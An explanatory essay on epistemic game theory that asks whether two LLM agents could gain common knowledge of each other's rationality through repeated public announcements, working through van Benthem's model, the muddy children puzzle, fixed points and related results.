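# Can repeated public announcements give AI agents common knowledge of each other's rationality?

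## Games, knowledge and public announcements

Game theory studies decisions in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Its predictions often depend on the assumption that all the parties are rational, all of them know that all are rational, all of them know that all know it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. With it, a player can often work out what a stranger will do from the stranger's interests alone. One proposal from logic is that the players could produce this knowledge by each announcing in public that it is rational, and repeating the announcements until nobody learns anything from them.

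Suppose two companies have each built an LLM agent, a large language model that chooses actions and sends messages on its own or on someone's behalf. Call the agents A and E. They must act at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Each would make one choice if it were sure the other was rational, but might well make a different one if it were not sure. They have no history with each other, but both can post messages on a shared channel before they act. Could they become sure of each other's rationality by announcing that they are rational as many times as necessary?

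### A game solved by elimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. When all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is just an action. A strategy profile is one strategy from each player. A and E play the game that van Benthem (2007) used as his running example in *Rational Dynamics and Epistemic Logic in Games*. A picks a row, E picks a column, and each cell shows their payoffs.

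| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | A 2, E 3 | A 2, E 2 | A 1, E 1 |
| e | A 0, E 2 | A 4, E 0 | A 1, E 0 |
| f | A 0, E 1 | A 1, E 4 | A 2, E 0 |

Both agents know this table, and their knowledge of it is itself common knowledge. (For the products of two rival companies that is already a fair amount to assume.)

A rational player, in the usual sense of decision theory, has probabilities for what the other will do and picks a strategy with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. If A picks row r, its expected payoff is

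$$EU_A(r) = \sum_{k} p_A(k)\, u_A(r,k)$$

where k runs over E's columns, $p_A(k)$ is the probability that A gives to column k, and $u_A(r,k)$ is A's payoff in that cell.

Rationality in this sense does not determine what A will do, because A could believe anything about E. Suppose A thinks that E will pick c with probability q and a otherwise. Row d is worth 2 − q to A and row f is worth 2q, so A does better with f when q is above two thirds. Similarly, suppose E thinks that A will pick f with probability p and d otherwise. Column a is worth 3 − 2p to E and column b is worth 2 + 2p, so E does better with b when p is above one quarter.

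Column c is another matter, since no belief about A could make it a good choice. Going down the rows, a pays E 3, 2 and 1, while c pays 1, 0 and 0. One strategy strictly dominates another when it pays more against everything the other players might do:

$$u_i(s', t) > u_i(s, t) \quad \text{for every combination } t \text{ of the others' strategies.}$$

If every payoff in one list is higher than its counterpart in the other, the first list also has the higher average, whatever the weights. A rational player therefore never chooses a strictly dominated strategy.

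Iterated elimination removes every strictly dominated strategy from a game, then repeats the step on the smaller game until no more can be removed. Later rounds can remove strategies that earlier ones kept, because dominance depends on which strategies the other players still have. For example, a row that was undominated only because of its payoff in one column becomes dominated once that column is removed. Apt and Zvesper (2018), in *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, therefore define dominance relative to a restriction of the original game, meaning the part that remains.

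In van Benthem's game, column c goes first. This takes nothing more than E's own rationality; nobody has to know anything about anybody.

Row f is eliminated next. Against the two remaining columns, f gives A payoffs of 0 and 1, while d gives 2 and 2. But f was A's best reply to c, so A has reason to drop it only if A can count on E not to play c. This step therefore requires A to be rational and to know that E is rational.

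Once row f is eliminated, column b gives E payoffs of 2 and 0 in the remaining rows, while column a gives 3 and 2. E's only reason to choose b was the payoff of 4 in row f. To rule out that payoff, E must be confident that A has gone through the previous step, so E must know that A is rational and that A knows E is rational.

Row e then gives A 0 against the one remaining column, while row d gives A 2. A's reason to play e was the 4 it would get against b, so A can rule out e only if it knows that E has ruled out b. A therefore has to know that E knows that A knows that E is rational. The profile (d, a) remains, with 2 for A and 3 for E. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain by switching strategy alone.

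Van Benthem takes this account of the steps from the economist Ken Binmore, and observes that a table with more eliminations requires deeper knowledge. Suppose A and E are both rational, and each knows that the other is, but neither knows anything further. A can still rule out c, and so drop f, but E cannot tell that A has done this. None of A's rows is strictly dominated in the full table, so as far as E knows, A might choose f. That leaves b open to E, which in turn leaves e open to A. They could end up at (e, a), where A gets nothing. To find the solution, they would need two more levels of knowledge about each other, one for E to drop b and a further one for A to drop e.

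### Knowing that others know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between mutual and common knowledge with a class of students. Every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. The lateness is mutual knowledge because everyone knows it. Then one student tells the class that the instructor said he would be late again. Now everyone also knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes the lateness common knowledge.

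A fact is mutual knowledge of level 1 when everyone knows it, and of level m + 1 when everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge of level m. It is common knowledge when it is mutual knowledge of every level. Van Benthem's game needs only a few of these levels, but the assumption of common knowledge covers all games, however many rounds they take.

Logicians make this precise with an epistemic model. The model contains a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be in the relevant respects. For each agent, the worlds fall into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same group. An agent knows a fact if it holds in every world of the group that contains the actual world. If $\Pi_i(w)$ is the group containing world w for agent i, and E is the set of worlds where a fact is true, then i knows the fact at w exactly when $\Pi_i(w) \subseteq E$.

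Knowledge in this sense is stronger than any actual person or machine has. Whatever an agent knows is true, the agent always knows what it knows and what it doesn't, and it knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

The economist Robert Aumann used these models in 1976 to characterise common knowledge without an infinite list of conditions. A chain of worlds starts at the actual world and moves to any world that some agent cannot distinguish from it, then to any world that some agent, possibly a different one, could not distinguish from that one, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world reachable in this way. Each step corresponds to one level of the nested sentences, so a world two steps away is one that the first agent thinks the second agent might consider possible. If the fact is false in any reachable world, it is not common knowledge, even if every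 agent is certain that this world is not the actual one.

The philosopher David Lewis had come at the subject from another side in his book *Convention* (1969), which contains the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. Lewis was worried that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many pieces of knowledge, so he spoke of reasons to believe, which a person can have without having drawn the conclusion. He also asked for a basis, some publicly observable state of affairs from which the reasons flow. In the reconstruction by the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, which Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, adopt with small changes, a state of affairs S makes a proposition P common knowledge in a group if S holds and four conditions are in place:

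1. If S holds, everyone in the group has reason to believe that it holds.
2. S gives everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe that S holds.
3. S gives everyone reason to believe P.
4. The members share standards of reasoning, so that whatever S indicates to one of them, that person has reason to believe it indicates to the rest.

The first and third conditions give A reason to believe P. The second gives A reason to believe that E has reason to believe S, and the fourth gives A reason to believe that S indicates P to E, as it does to A. A therefore has reason to believe that E has reason to believe P, and the same reasoning can be repeated for each higher level. In the classroom example, S is the student's remark, made aloud in front of everyone.

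Cubitt and Sugden have argued that Lewis and Aumann were describing different things, and a case devised by the philosopher Harvey Lederman supports them. Two ideal reasoners look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall, in full view of each other. Intuitively, they have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But eyesight has a margin of error, say 10 cm. For all the first knows, the mast looks 290 cm tall to the second, who in that case could not rule out that it looks 280 cm tall to the first. Twenty such steps lead down to 100 cm, so on Aumann's definition they do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Bozdag and Roy answer that on Lewis's definition they do. Someone can have a reason to believe something without having ruled out the alternative, and a chain of possibilities that haven't been ruled out, however long, gives no reason to believe that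 the mast is short.

That answer seems right about the sailboat, but nothing in Lewis's conditions guarantees that what the group has reason to believe is true, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate for that reason. People may also fail to believe what they have good reason to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ideal reasoners who have common reason to believe something will come to believe it in common, but one would have to check whether this holds for A and E.

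### Public announcements and the muddy children

In both accounts, the simplest source of common knowledge is a statement that everyone hears together. Epistemic logic models the public announcement of a true statement by deleting every world in which the statement is false. Apt and Zvesper credit Jan Plaza with introducing this idea in 1989. After the announcement of a plain fact, such as that it is raining, no world without rain remains, so no chain can lead to one and the fact is common knowledge. Announcing a statement about what people know can have a less simple effect, because the deletion changes what they know.

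The standard example is the puzzle of the muddy children. Three children have been playing outside, and the first two have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is dirty, then asks whether anyone knows if she is dirty. The children all answer truthfully at the same time, and he asks again.

Each child may be dirty (D) or clean (C), which makes eight worlds. The actual one is DDC. Van Benthem follows the model as it shrinks:

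| Announcement | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 8 |
| The father says that at least one child is dirty | CCC | 7 |
| All three children say that they do not know their own state | DCC, CDC, CCD | 4 |
| The first two say that they now know, the third that she does not | DDD, CDD, DCD | 1 |

The second deletion removes DCC, CDC and CCD. In DCC, the first child would have seen two clean faces, concluded from her father's words that she was dirty, and said that she knew. Nobody said so, which rules out DCC, and the same reasoning rules out CDC and CCD. In the actual world, DDC, the first child sees one dirty face and one clean one, which fits both DDC and CDC. Once CDC is deleted, she knows that she is dirty, and the second child finds out in the same way. The third child sees two dirty faces and cannot choose between DDC and DDD until she hears the others' answers.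 In general, if k children are dirty, no child can tell whether she is dirty in the first k − 1 rounds, and all the dirty ones can in round k.

The father told the children something they all already knew, since each could see at least one dirty face. But they lacked knowledge about one another, as Aumann's chains show. In DDC the first child cannot exclude CDC. In CDC the second child would see no mud and could not exclude CCC. So before the father spoke, a chain of two steps led from the actual world to one in which everybody is clean, and the first child did not know that the second knew that anyone was dirty. His announcement broke this chain by ruling out CCC. If he had whispered it to each child separately, with the others unaware, nobody would have learned anything, and the questions would not have helped any child work out whether they were dirty.

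The repetition works in a similar way. When the father asks his question a second time, the first two children answer differently because of what everyone learned from their first answers. Each "I don't know" eliminates some possible worlds, and the same question has a different answer in the smaller model that remains.

Deleting worlds after an announcement assumes that the statement is true and that everyone takes it as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* identifies truth as a crucial assumption of the puzzle, since a false announcement could produce common belief but not common knowledge. Everyone must also hear the announcement and know that everyone else hears it, which children in one room can take for granted but programs exchanging messages over a network cannot. The first child's inference also depends on the second child's competence. If the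 second child had not been following, she would still have said that she did not know, and the first child could have learned nothing from her answer.

### What follows from common belief in rationality

The link between elimination and common knowledge is a result of the 1980s. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working independently, asked which strategies a player could choose without contradicting common knowledge of the game and of everybody's rationality. They called these strategies rationalizable. One finds them by repeatedly striking out every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about what remains. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1987) and Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang (1988) were among the first to put the players' beliefs about each other into the model explicitly and derive the behaviour from them. Apt and Zvesper later extended the result to games with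 infinitely many strategies. In its simplest form it runs:

> If the players are rational, and commonly believe that they are, then each of them plays a strategy that survives the iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

Common belief is like common knowledge with "believes" in place of "knows" at every level. The beliefs are firm but could in principle be false, so the theorem separately assumes that the players are rational.

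The proof starts with the set of all worlds in which the players are rational and commonly believe that they are, and a list of every strategy that anyone plays in those worlds. In each of these worlds, every player regards only worlds in the set as possible, because otherwise the common belief would fail at some level. So every player expects the others to play strategies from the list. Being rational, each player also chooses a strategy that is optimal given that expectation.

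In the full game, the first round of elimination removes no strategy on the list, because each is optimal for some belief and a strictly dominated strategy never is. In the second round, each is still optimal for a belief about the remaining strategies, so that round removes none of them either, and the same argument applies to every later round. In van Benthem's game only d and a survive, so if A and E are rational and commonly believe that they are, A plays d and E plays a.

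Conversely, a player with suitable beliefs could choose any strategy that survives, under common belief in rationality. This direction requires counting mixed strategies, which pick an action at random with fixed probabilities, as dominating alternatives alongside the plain ones. The handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory* cites the equivalence of the two conditions as a well-known example of the field's work.

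A strategy that survives the elimination can still lead to a bad outcome. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each may swerve or go straight. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, both get 3 if both swerve; if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other 4; if neither does, both get 0. Neither strategy strictly dominates the other, so nothing is eliminated. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability α expects α + 2 from swerving and 4α from going straight, and so goes straight if α is above two thirds. If both drivers are that confident, they crash. Neither has been irrational, and their rationality may have been common knowledge throughout. Announcing it again would not have helped, because they were wrong about each other's plans.

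Where elimination leads to a single profile, the theorem gives A and E what they want, provided that they already have common belief in rationality. The worlds and the agents' groupings of them are fixed from the start, as is whether that common belief holds at the actual world, and the proof doesn't address how two agents who lack it might acquire it. Van Benthem saw this reliance on fixed models as a limit of the standard analyses and proposed treating elimination as a process of learning instead. Like the children, the players would make repeated announcements, in their case that they are rational, and delete worlds each time. The first model would be the payoff table itself.

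## How repeated announcements of rationality solve a game

In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Pacuit (2012) summarizes van Benthem's proposal that models with common knowledge of rationality are those that remain after players repeatedly announce that they are rational, until another announcement would change nothing.

This is the best argument that A and E could reach common knowledge by talking. Both must know the payoff table, read the same channel, and post only what is true, but neither needs to know anything about the other's rationality beforehand.

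### The payoff table as an epistemic model

Each cell of the payoff table becomes a possible world, which specifies what A does and what E does. Nothing else is uncertain, because the payoffs are common knowledge. The running example has nine worlds, from (d, a) to (f, c). Each agent knows its own action but not the other's, so A cannot distinguish between worlds in the same row, and E cannot distinguish between worlds in the same column. If the actual world is (d, a), A considers (d, a), (d, b) and (d, c) possible, while E considers (d, a), (e, a) and (f, a) possible.

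Very little is common knowledge in this model. By Aumann's test, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every world reachable through a chain of uncertainties. At (d, a), A cannot rule out (d, c), which is in the same row, and at (d, c), E cannot rule out (f, c), which is in the same column. Two such steps are enough to connect any two cells, so a statement is common knowledge only if it is true in the whole table.

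In *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, Apt and Zvesper extend the approach to a wider class of games. They take the model to describe the moment after each player has privately selected a strategy and before the players have exchanged any information. Van Benthem admits that this is a little naive, since an agent that is still deliberating does not yet know what it will do. For A and E, one can imagine that each has chosen an action but not yet submitted it.

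### What an agent can truthfully announce

A could post that it has chosen d. Van Benthem sets this aside as no more interesting than solving a card game by showing everyone your hand. He wants statements that would make sense in any game, so they cannot name a specific action. He also normally lets players announce only what they know to be true.

"My action is best" is the obvious thing to say, and it usually breaks that last rule. An action is a best response in a given world if no other action would have paid the agent more against what the other agent does there. In the running example, the best responses are in these cells:

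| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | best for A and E | neither | neither |
| e | best for E | best for A | neither |
| f | neither | best for E | best for A |

Suppose A has chosen d. This is A's best response to a, but not to b or c, and A does not know which of the three E has chosen. Rows e and f are not best against all three columns either, and no column is best for E against all three rows. So each agent's action is best in three of the nine worlds, but the agent does not know this in any of them. An agent could know that its action was best only if that action was best whatever the other agent did, and in most games it has no such action.

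Van Benthem therefore uses two weaker statements. Write ⟨j⟩ for "player j considers it possible that". Weak rationality, or WR, is the statement

$$WR_j:\quad \text{for every alternative } x,\ \ \langle j\rangle\,\big(j\text{'s action pays } j \text{ at least as much as } x\big)$$

and strong rationality, or SR, is the statement

$$SR_j:\quad \langle j\rangle\,\big(\text{for every alternative } x,\ j\text{'s action pays } j \text{ at least as much as } x\big).$$

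Weak and strong rationality differ only in the order of "for every alternative" and "considers it possible". For every alternative x, a weakly rational player considers possible some situation in which x would have been no better than its action, but this situation may differ for each x. A strongly rational player considers possible a single situation in which its action is as good as any alternative. If $B_j$ means "j's action is a best response", strong rationality is $\langle j\rangle B_j$.

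Strong rationality implies weak rationality, but the converse fails. In one of van Benthem's examples, A has two rows and E has three columns. Column a pays E 2 against the first row and 0 against the second, column b pays 0 and 2, and column c pays 1 and 1. An E that has chosen c is weakly rational, because c does better than b against the first row and better than a against the second. It isn't strongly rational, because c is not the best reply to either row. (If E thought the two rows equally likely, it would expect 1 from every column and could sensibly pick c. But these models have no probabilities in them, so "rational" here does not mean quite what it meant when A and E were maximising expected payoffs.)

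An agent always knows whether it is weakly rational and whether it is strongly rational. Whether A is weakly rational depends on its action and on which worlds it considers possible. This action and these possible worlds are the same in every world that A cannot tell apart from the actual one. So if A is weakly rational in one of these worlds, it is weakly rational in all of them, which is what it means for A to know that it is weakly rational.

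### From nine worlds to one

Suppose the actual world is (d, a). Both agents post that they are weakly rational, read each other's posts, delete the worlds in which either post would have been false, and post again.

| Round | Where the announcement is false | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In column c, which pays E less than column a in every row | 6 |
| 2 | In row f, which pays A less than row d in both remaining columns | 4 |
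| 3 | In column b, which pays E less than column a in both remaining rows | 2 |
| 4 | In row e, which pays A less than row d in the only remaining column | 1 |

These are the steps of the elimination, in the same order, but the agents no longer need to start with any knowledge of each other's rationality. At first A considers (d, c) possible, and E's action there is strictly dominated, so A does not even know that E is weakly rational. The first round removes column c from the model and makes it common knowledge that E has not chosen c, and the second round starts from this smaller model.

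The agents also don't need to start with the nested knowledge that the later steps required when they had only their own reasoning. Each announcement makes its result common knowledge, so every level of nested knowledge about that result is in place before a later step needs it. After the fourth round, each agent knows what the other has chosen, and this is also common knowledge.

Suppose instead that A has chosen e and E has chosen a. The first three rounds go as before, since both agents are still weakly rational as the model shrinks. By the fourth round, A knows that E has chosen a, against which e gives A 0 and d gives A 2, so A can no longer truthfully repeat its statement. If they had chosen (d, b), E would have had to stop in the third round. The worlds that survive every round are those in which both agents could truthfully repeat the announcement for ever.

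So the announcements do not move an agent from a bad action to a good one. If A finds in the fourth round that it can't repeat its claim, it would presumably want to switch to d before submitting, but the model cannot represent a change of mind.

The deletions are also only as reliable as the announcements. Apt and Zvesper make them safe by explicitly assuming that the players cannot deviate from the protocol, and so do not choose their announcements strategically. Van Benthem avoids some of the difficulty by treating the conversation mainly as one that each player imagines, though he allows that it can also be real communication.

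### Why announcing and eliminating give the same result

Take any statement and any epistemic model, and keep announcing the statement, each time keeping only the worlds in which it is true. In a finite model this must stop having an effect at some point. The model that remains is the announcement limit, which van Benthem writes as #(φ, M) for a statement φ and a starting model M. His theorem about weak rationality, for finite games, is:

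If weak rationality is announced repeatedly, starting from the full payoff table, until the announcement rules out no more worlds, the worlds that remain are exactly the strategy profiles that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

$WR_j$ is false when some alternative action x gives j a strictly higher payoff than its own action in every world that j considers possible. In the full table, those worlds cover every action the other player might take, so $WR_j$ is false exactly when j's action is strictly dominated. The first announcement therefore deletes the same rows and columns as the first round of elimination.

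The worlds left after the first announcement again form a table, and every combination of a remaining row and a remaining column is still a world. The table is therefore the full model of the smaller game. The same argument applies to the second announcement and the second round of elimination, and so on until neither announcement nor elimination removes anything more.

The argument requires the model to contain a world for every combination of actions. Apt and Zvesper illustrate this with a model of a two-by-two game that contains only two worlds, (U, L) and (D, R). If one player announces U and the other announces R, no world fits both announcements, so the model is empty. Yet restricting the game to U and R would leave the profile (U, R). Full payoff tables avoid this problem because an agent's announcement about its own action always deletes entire rows or columns.

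The announcements never delete everything. In any remaining column, no other row can strictly dominate the row that gives A the highest payoff. So at least one row survives every round, and by the same reasoning at least one column does. A game with m rows and n columns can therefore have at most m + n − 2 rounds that delete anything. For three rows and three columns the maximum is four, and the running example takes all four.

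Van Benthem says the theorem is mathematically elementary and largely restates what people already knew. Its treatment of rationality is new. The older theorem assumed common belief in rationality, whereas here the agents reach common knowledge of weak rationality through a sequence of public events, each with a definite effect. Weak rationality is common knowledge in the announcement limit because it is true in every world that remains.

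### Why one announcement is not enough

Even if both agents say in public that they are weakly rational, and everyone believes them, a single round of announcements does not make their weak rationality common knowledge here. One round would be enough for a plain fact, and the running example shows why the two cases differ.

Before the first announcement, no row is strictly dominated, so A is weakly rational in all nine worlds and its weak rationality is common knowledge. The first round of announcements then deletes column c. Choosing f was weakly rational only because E might have chosen c, so A's weak rationality is now false in (f, a) and (f, b), which both remain in the model. If E chose a, it considers (f, a) possible and no longer knows that A is weakly rational, so A's weak rationality is no longer common knowledge.

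This can happen because the statement is about what A considers possible, and A considers fewer things possible after hearing from E. When A says for the second time that it is weakly rational, it claims to meet a higher standard, so E learns something new from the same words. The second round restores common knowledge of A's rationality by deleting row f, but an E that has chosen b can then no longer justify that choice, so E's rationality is in doubt. The third round restores common knowledge of E's rationality but puts A's in doubt again. Both are common knowledge only after the fourth round.

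Strong rationality behaves the same way. E's announcement makes E's rationality common knowledge, but it may also delete the only world that justified one of A's actions.

Van Benthem calls a statement self-fulfilling in a model if its announcement limit contains at least one world. The statement is then true in every world of the limit, so it is common knowledge there. If the limit is empty, he calls the statement self-refuting. Weak rationality is self-fulfilling in the full model of every finite game, because each round leaves at least one row and one column.

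The muddy children's statement "none of us knows" is self-refuting. After the father has spoken, announcing it a second time would leave only DDD, and a third announcement would eliminate DDD too. In the actual case, the children can't truthfully make even the second announcement, because the statement is already false after the first round. *Muddy Waters* (2025) traces the puzzle in such stories to this change in the statement's truth value. Truthful public announcements of ignorance eventually lead to knowledge. The announcement that the agents are rational may also become false at some point if an agent has chosen badly, but there are always some choices for which it stays true however often it is repeated.

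Whether either label applies depends on the model. If the father had said nothing, the children's statement of ignorance would have been true in all eight worlds, and repeating it would never have deleted any. The terms' definitions have also changed since 2007. Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, calls a statement self-refuting if, whenever it is true, a single announcement makes it false. The children's statement doesn't meet that definition, because in DDD it is still true after the first announcement.

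### Strong rationality as a greatest fixed point

If A and E announce strong rationality in the running example, the model again shrinks from nine worlds to six, four, two and one. Each step follows from the table of best responses. Column c goes first because it contains no cell that is best for E. This removes (f, c), the only cell in row f that was best for A, so row f goes next. That removes (f, b), the only cell in column b that was best for E, so column b goes. That removes (e, b), the only cell in row e that was best for A, so row e goes too. Only (d, a) is left. It is best for both agents, so its survival does not depend on any other cell.

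A world survives, then, if each agent can point to a world that justifies its action and that also survives. This sounds circular, since it defines the surviving worlds by means of the surviving worlds. Logicians deal with such definitions by looking for a fixed point. For any set of worlds X, let F(X) be the set of worlds in which both of these hold:

- E considers possible some world in X where E's action is a best response.
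- A considers possible some world in X where A's action is a best response.

A set is a fixed point if F(X) = X. There can be several of them, and the announcement limit of strong rationality is the largest. Van Benthem writes it as

$$\nu p.\ \big(\langle E\rangle (B_E \wedge p)\ \wedge\ \langle A\rangle (B_A \wedge p)\big)$$

where νp means "the largest set p such that the following describes exactly the worlds in p". In words, it is the largest set of worlds from which each agent can see a world that is best for it and that is itself in the set.

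The proof that this set is the announcement limit has two parts. First, the announcements never delete a world in the set. Such a world could be deleted only after one of the worlds that justify it, but those are in the set too, so no world in the set can be the first deleted. Second, every world that survives all the announcements is in the set. The worlds that justify a survivor must also have survived, or another announcement would have deleted it. The survivors therefore form a fixed point, and the set contains them because it is the largest fixed point.

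The fixed point has to be the largest one because the empty set is also always a fixed point, since it contains no worlds that could justify including any. Repeated announcement finds the largest fixed point by starting with every world and deleting worlds only when necessary.

Strong rationality suits this method because it is an existential statement, which requires only that certain things be possible. Deleting worlds can make such a statement false, but never true. So if an agent cannot justify an action now, it cannot justify that action later, when fewer worlds remain. Statements about what someone knows do not have this property, since deleting worlds can make an agent know something it did not know before.

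Consequently, agents on a network, who may well post at different times, can reach the same limit as if they had posted simultaneously. Van Benthem shows this for the case in which E announces its strong rationality first and A answers, although the models along the way may differ. In the muddy children puzzle, speaking in turn can change the result. The first child's "I don't know" deletes only DCC, which lets the second child infer that she is dirty. After the second child says so, the first can't learn whether she is dirty herself from anything the others say about what they know.

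Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, proves that the order of announcements doesn't affect the limit for any pair of existential statements. This holds because if one model is part of another, it remains part of it after the same existential statement is announced in both. He also shows, for a wider class of models than van Benthem's, that only existential statements and their equivalents have this property.

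Existential statements such as strong rationality also have a computational advantage. Van Benthem shows that a decidable logic is enough to describe their announcement limits. Describing the limits of arbitrary statements requires an undecidable logic, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question posed in it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes

The running example happens to have a single solution that takes four rounds to find. Two better-known games behave quite differently. In van Benthem's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are:

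| | E defects | E cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| A defects | A 1, E 1 | A 3, E 0 |
| A cooperates | A 0, E 3 | A 2, E 2 |

Whatever E does, A gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and the same is true of E. Cooperation is never a best response, so no agent that has chosen it can truthfully say that it is strongly rational, or even weakly rational. One announcement of rationality by both agents therefore eliminates three of the model's four worlds, leaving the one in which both defect. This is also one of the rare games where an agent could make the bolder claim that its action is best, because an agent that has defected knows this without knowing anything about the other.

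The announcements have fully worked, but both agents get 1 when they could have had 2. Common knowledge of rationality does not help the agents cooperate in this game, even if the companies behind A and E hoped it would.

In Battle of the Sexes, two people would rather spend the evening together than apart, but each has a different idea of where to go:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| c | A 2, E 1 | A 0, E 0 |
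| d | A 0, E 0 | A 1, E 2 |

Both (c, a) and (d, b) are Nash equilibria. A prefers the first and E the second. Every action is a best response to some action of the other player, so strong rationality is true in all four worlds. It is therefore already common knowledge, and announcing it deletes no worlds. Even (c, b) remains, where A chose c hoping that E would choose a, E chose b hoping that A would choose d, and both get nothing.

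Each of (c, a) and (d, b) is a fixed point by itself, and either would do as a solution. But the announcements lead to the largest fixed point, which here is the whole table, so they don't select a smaller one.

Van Benthem considers a different statement, but it does not help the agents in this game. Suppose they have decided on one of the two equilibria, and each announces that, for all it knows, they are in an equilibrium. Each row and each column contains an equilibrium, so the statement is true everywhere, and announcing it rules out no outcomes.

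No statement of this general kind can help. In both (c, a) and (d, b), both agents have chosen best responses, and each considers one other world possible, in which neither has. So any sentence about best responses and what the agents know about them is either true in both worlds or false in both. The same goes for (c, b) and (d, a). To choose between the equilibria, someone has to name an action or an outcome, which van Benthem ruled out at the start to keep the announcements general.

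Outside information can start the process. Van Benthem compares it to the father's remark to the muddy children, without which their conversation would never get going. Suppose A and E learn publicly, from a source both trust, that the outcome (d, b) will not happen, which leaves three worlds. If E has chosen b, the world must be (c, b), where b is not a best response, and if A has chosen d, it must be (d, a), where d is not a best response. A single announcement of strong rationality then rules out both worlds and leaves only (c, a).

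## When the result depends on the wording and the game

The conversation between A and E ended with a single world partly because their table was finite, they chose at the same time, and both understood "rational" in the same way, without any probabilities. Some changes to this set-up are harmless, but others leave the agents with a different solution or with none. One small change in the meaning of "rational" makes their announcements have no effect.

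### Games with infinitely many strategies

Van Benthem's theorem is about finite games. Apt and Zvesper extend it to games of any size, where the announcements may have to go on forever. Suppose A and E each name a number from 0 to 1, and each gets a penalty equal to the distance between its own number and half of the other's. Half of the other's number is at most 1/2, so naming 1/2 is strictly better than naming anything higher. After both have announced that they are weakly rational, only the numbers up to 1/2 remain. Half of the other's number is now at most 1/4, so the second round removes everything above 1/4. After n rounds, the numbers from 0 to $1/2^n$ remain. Only 0 survives every round, but no finite number of rounds removes all the other numbers.

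Apt and Zvesper handle such games by adding an infinite stage after all the finite rounds. This stage keeps the worlds that survived every round. Here it leaves only the world in which both agents name 0, and elimination stops. Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, point out that elimination always ends by the first infinite stage if payoffs change continuously and each player's strategies form a compact set, such as an interval that includes both endpoints.

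Other games need announcements beyond the infinite stage. Suppose A can also make a bet, gaining 1 if E's number is above 0 and losing 1 if it is 0. If A bets, E's penalty is its own number. After any finite number of rounds, the bet is still worth considering, because E may have named a positive number. After the infinite stage, E's number can only be 0, so the bet is a certain loss, and A and E need one more announcement to rule it out.

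Repeated announcements can also eliminate every world in an infinite game. Suppose each agent may name any whole number from 0 upwards and wants to be exactly one higher than the other. Naming 0 is never best, so announcing strong rationality deletes it. Naming 1 was best only against 0, so it goes next, then 2, and in the end nothing is left. Van Benthem shows that in a finite game some worlds always survive because they justify one another in a loop. Here no loop can form, because each number depends on a lower one.

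### Which alternatives count

Apt and Zvesper prove two theorems about slightly different announcements. In the first, each player announces that its strategy is optimal in the remaining game, by whatever standard of optimality that player uses. Repeating this announcement leaves exactly the strategy profiles that survive the corresponding elimination. In the second, each player announces that its strategy is optimal given what it knows, which they call rationality. The result is the same only if each player compares its strategy with the right alternatives.

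A comparison is global if it covers all the strategies the player had in the original game, and local if it covers only those still in play. This difference seems not to matter for strict dominance in a finite game. If row f is worse than a row already eliminated, it is also worse than some remaining row, because a row is eliminated only when another row is better.

It does matter once "still in play" means "in the part of the game that the player considers possible", because a player knows its own action. Suppose A has chosen f in the running example. It considers (f, a), (f, b) and (f, c) possible. This part of the game contains only one row, so A has no other row to compare with f and concludes that f is optimal. It would have concluded the same about d or e. E likewise considers all three rows possible but only its own column, so even the strictly dominated column c counts as optimal.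 "I am rational" is therefore true in all nine worlds, and announcing it, even repeatedly, deletes none of them.

The second theorem requires that whether a strategy counts as optimal not depend on which of the player's own strategies are in the part of the game under consideration. A global comparison meets this condition because it always compares a strategy with every strategy on the player's original list. A's private knowledge then matters only for which columns E may have chosen, and those are all the columns left in the table. So f is optimal given what A knows exactly when it is optimal in the table, and the second theorem follows from the first. Van Benthem's statements also avoid the problem. Weak rationality compares an action with every action left in the table, including those the agent knows it has not chosen, and strong rationality compares it with every action in the original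 game.

When A or E posts "I am rational", the other therefore has to know whether it means the local or the global version. An agent could sincerely post the local version after any choice, and if the other agent took it for the global version, that other agent would delete worlds it should have kept. Apt and Zvesper allow different players to use different standards, as long as the listeners know which one each speaker means.

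### Leaving out probability

Van Benthem admits that he ignored probability and mixed strategies throughout. To see what this costs, suppose that A has three rows, E has two columns, and A's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| M | 1 | 1 |

M is weakly rational, since it does better than T against right and better than B against left. But no belief about E makes M the best choice. If A thinks that E will choose left with probability p, it expects 3p from T and 3(1 − p) from B. The larger of these is at least 1.5, while M always gives 1. A could also toss a coin between T and B and expect 1.5 whatever E does. M stays in the model however many times both agents announce weak rationality, even though an agent that maximizes expected payoff would never choose it.

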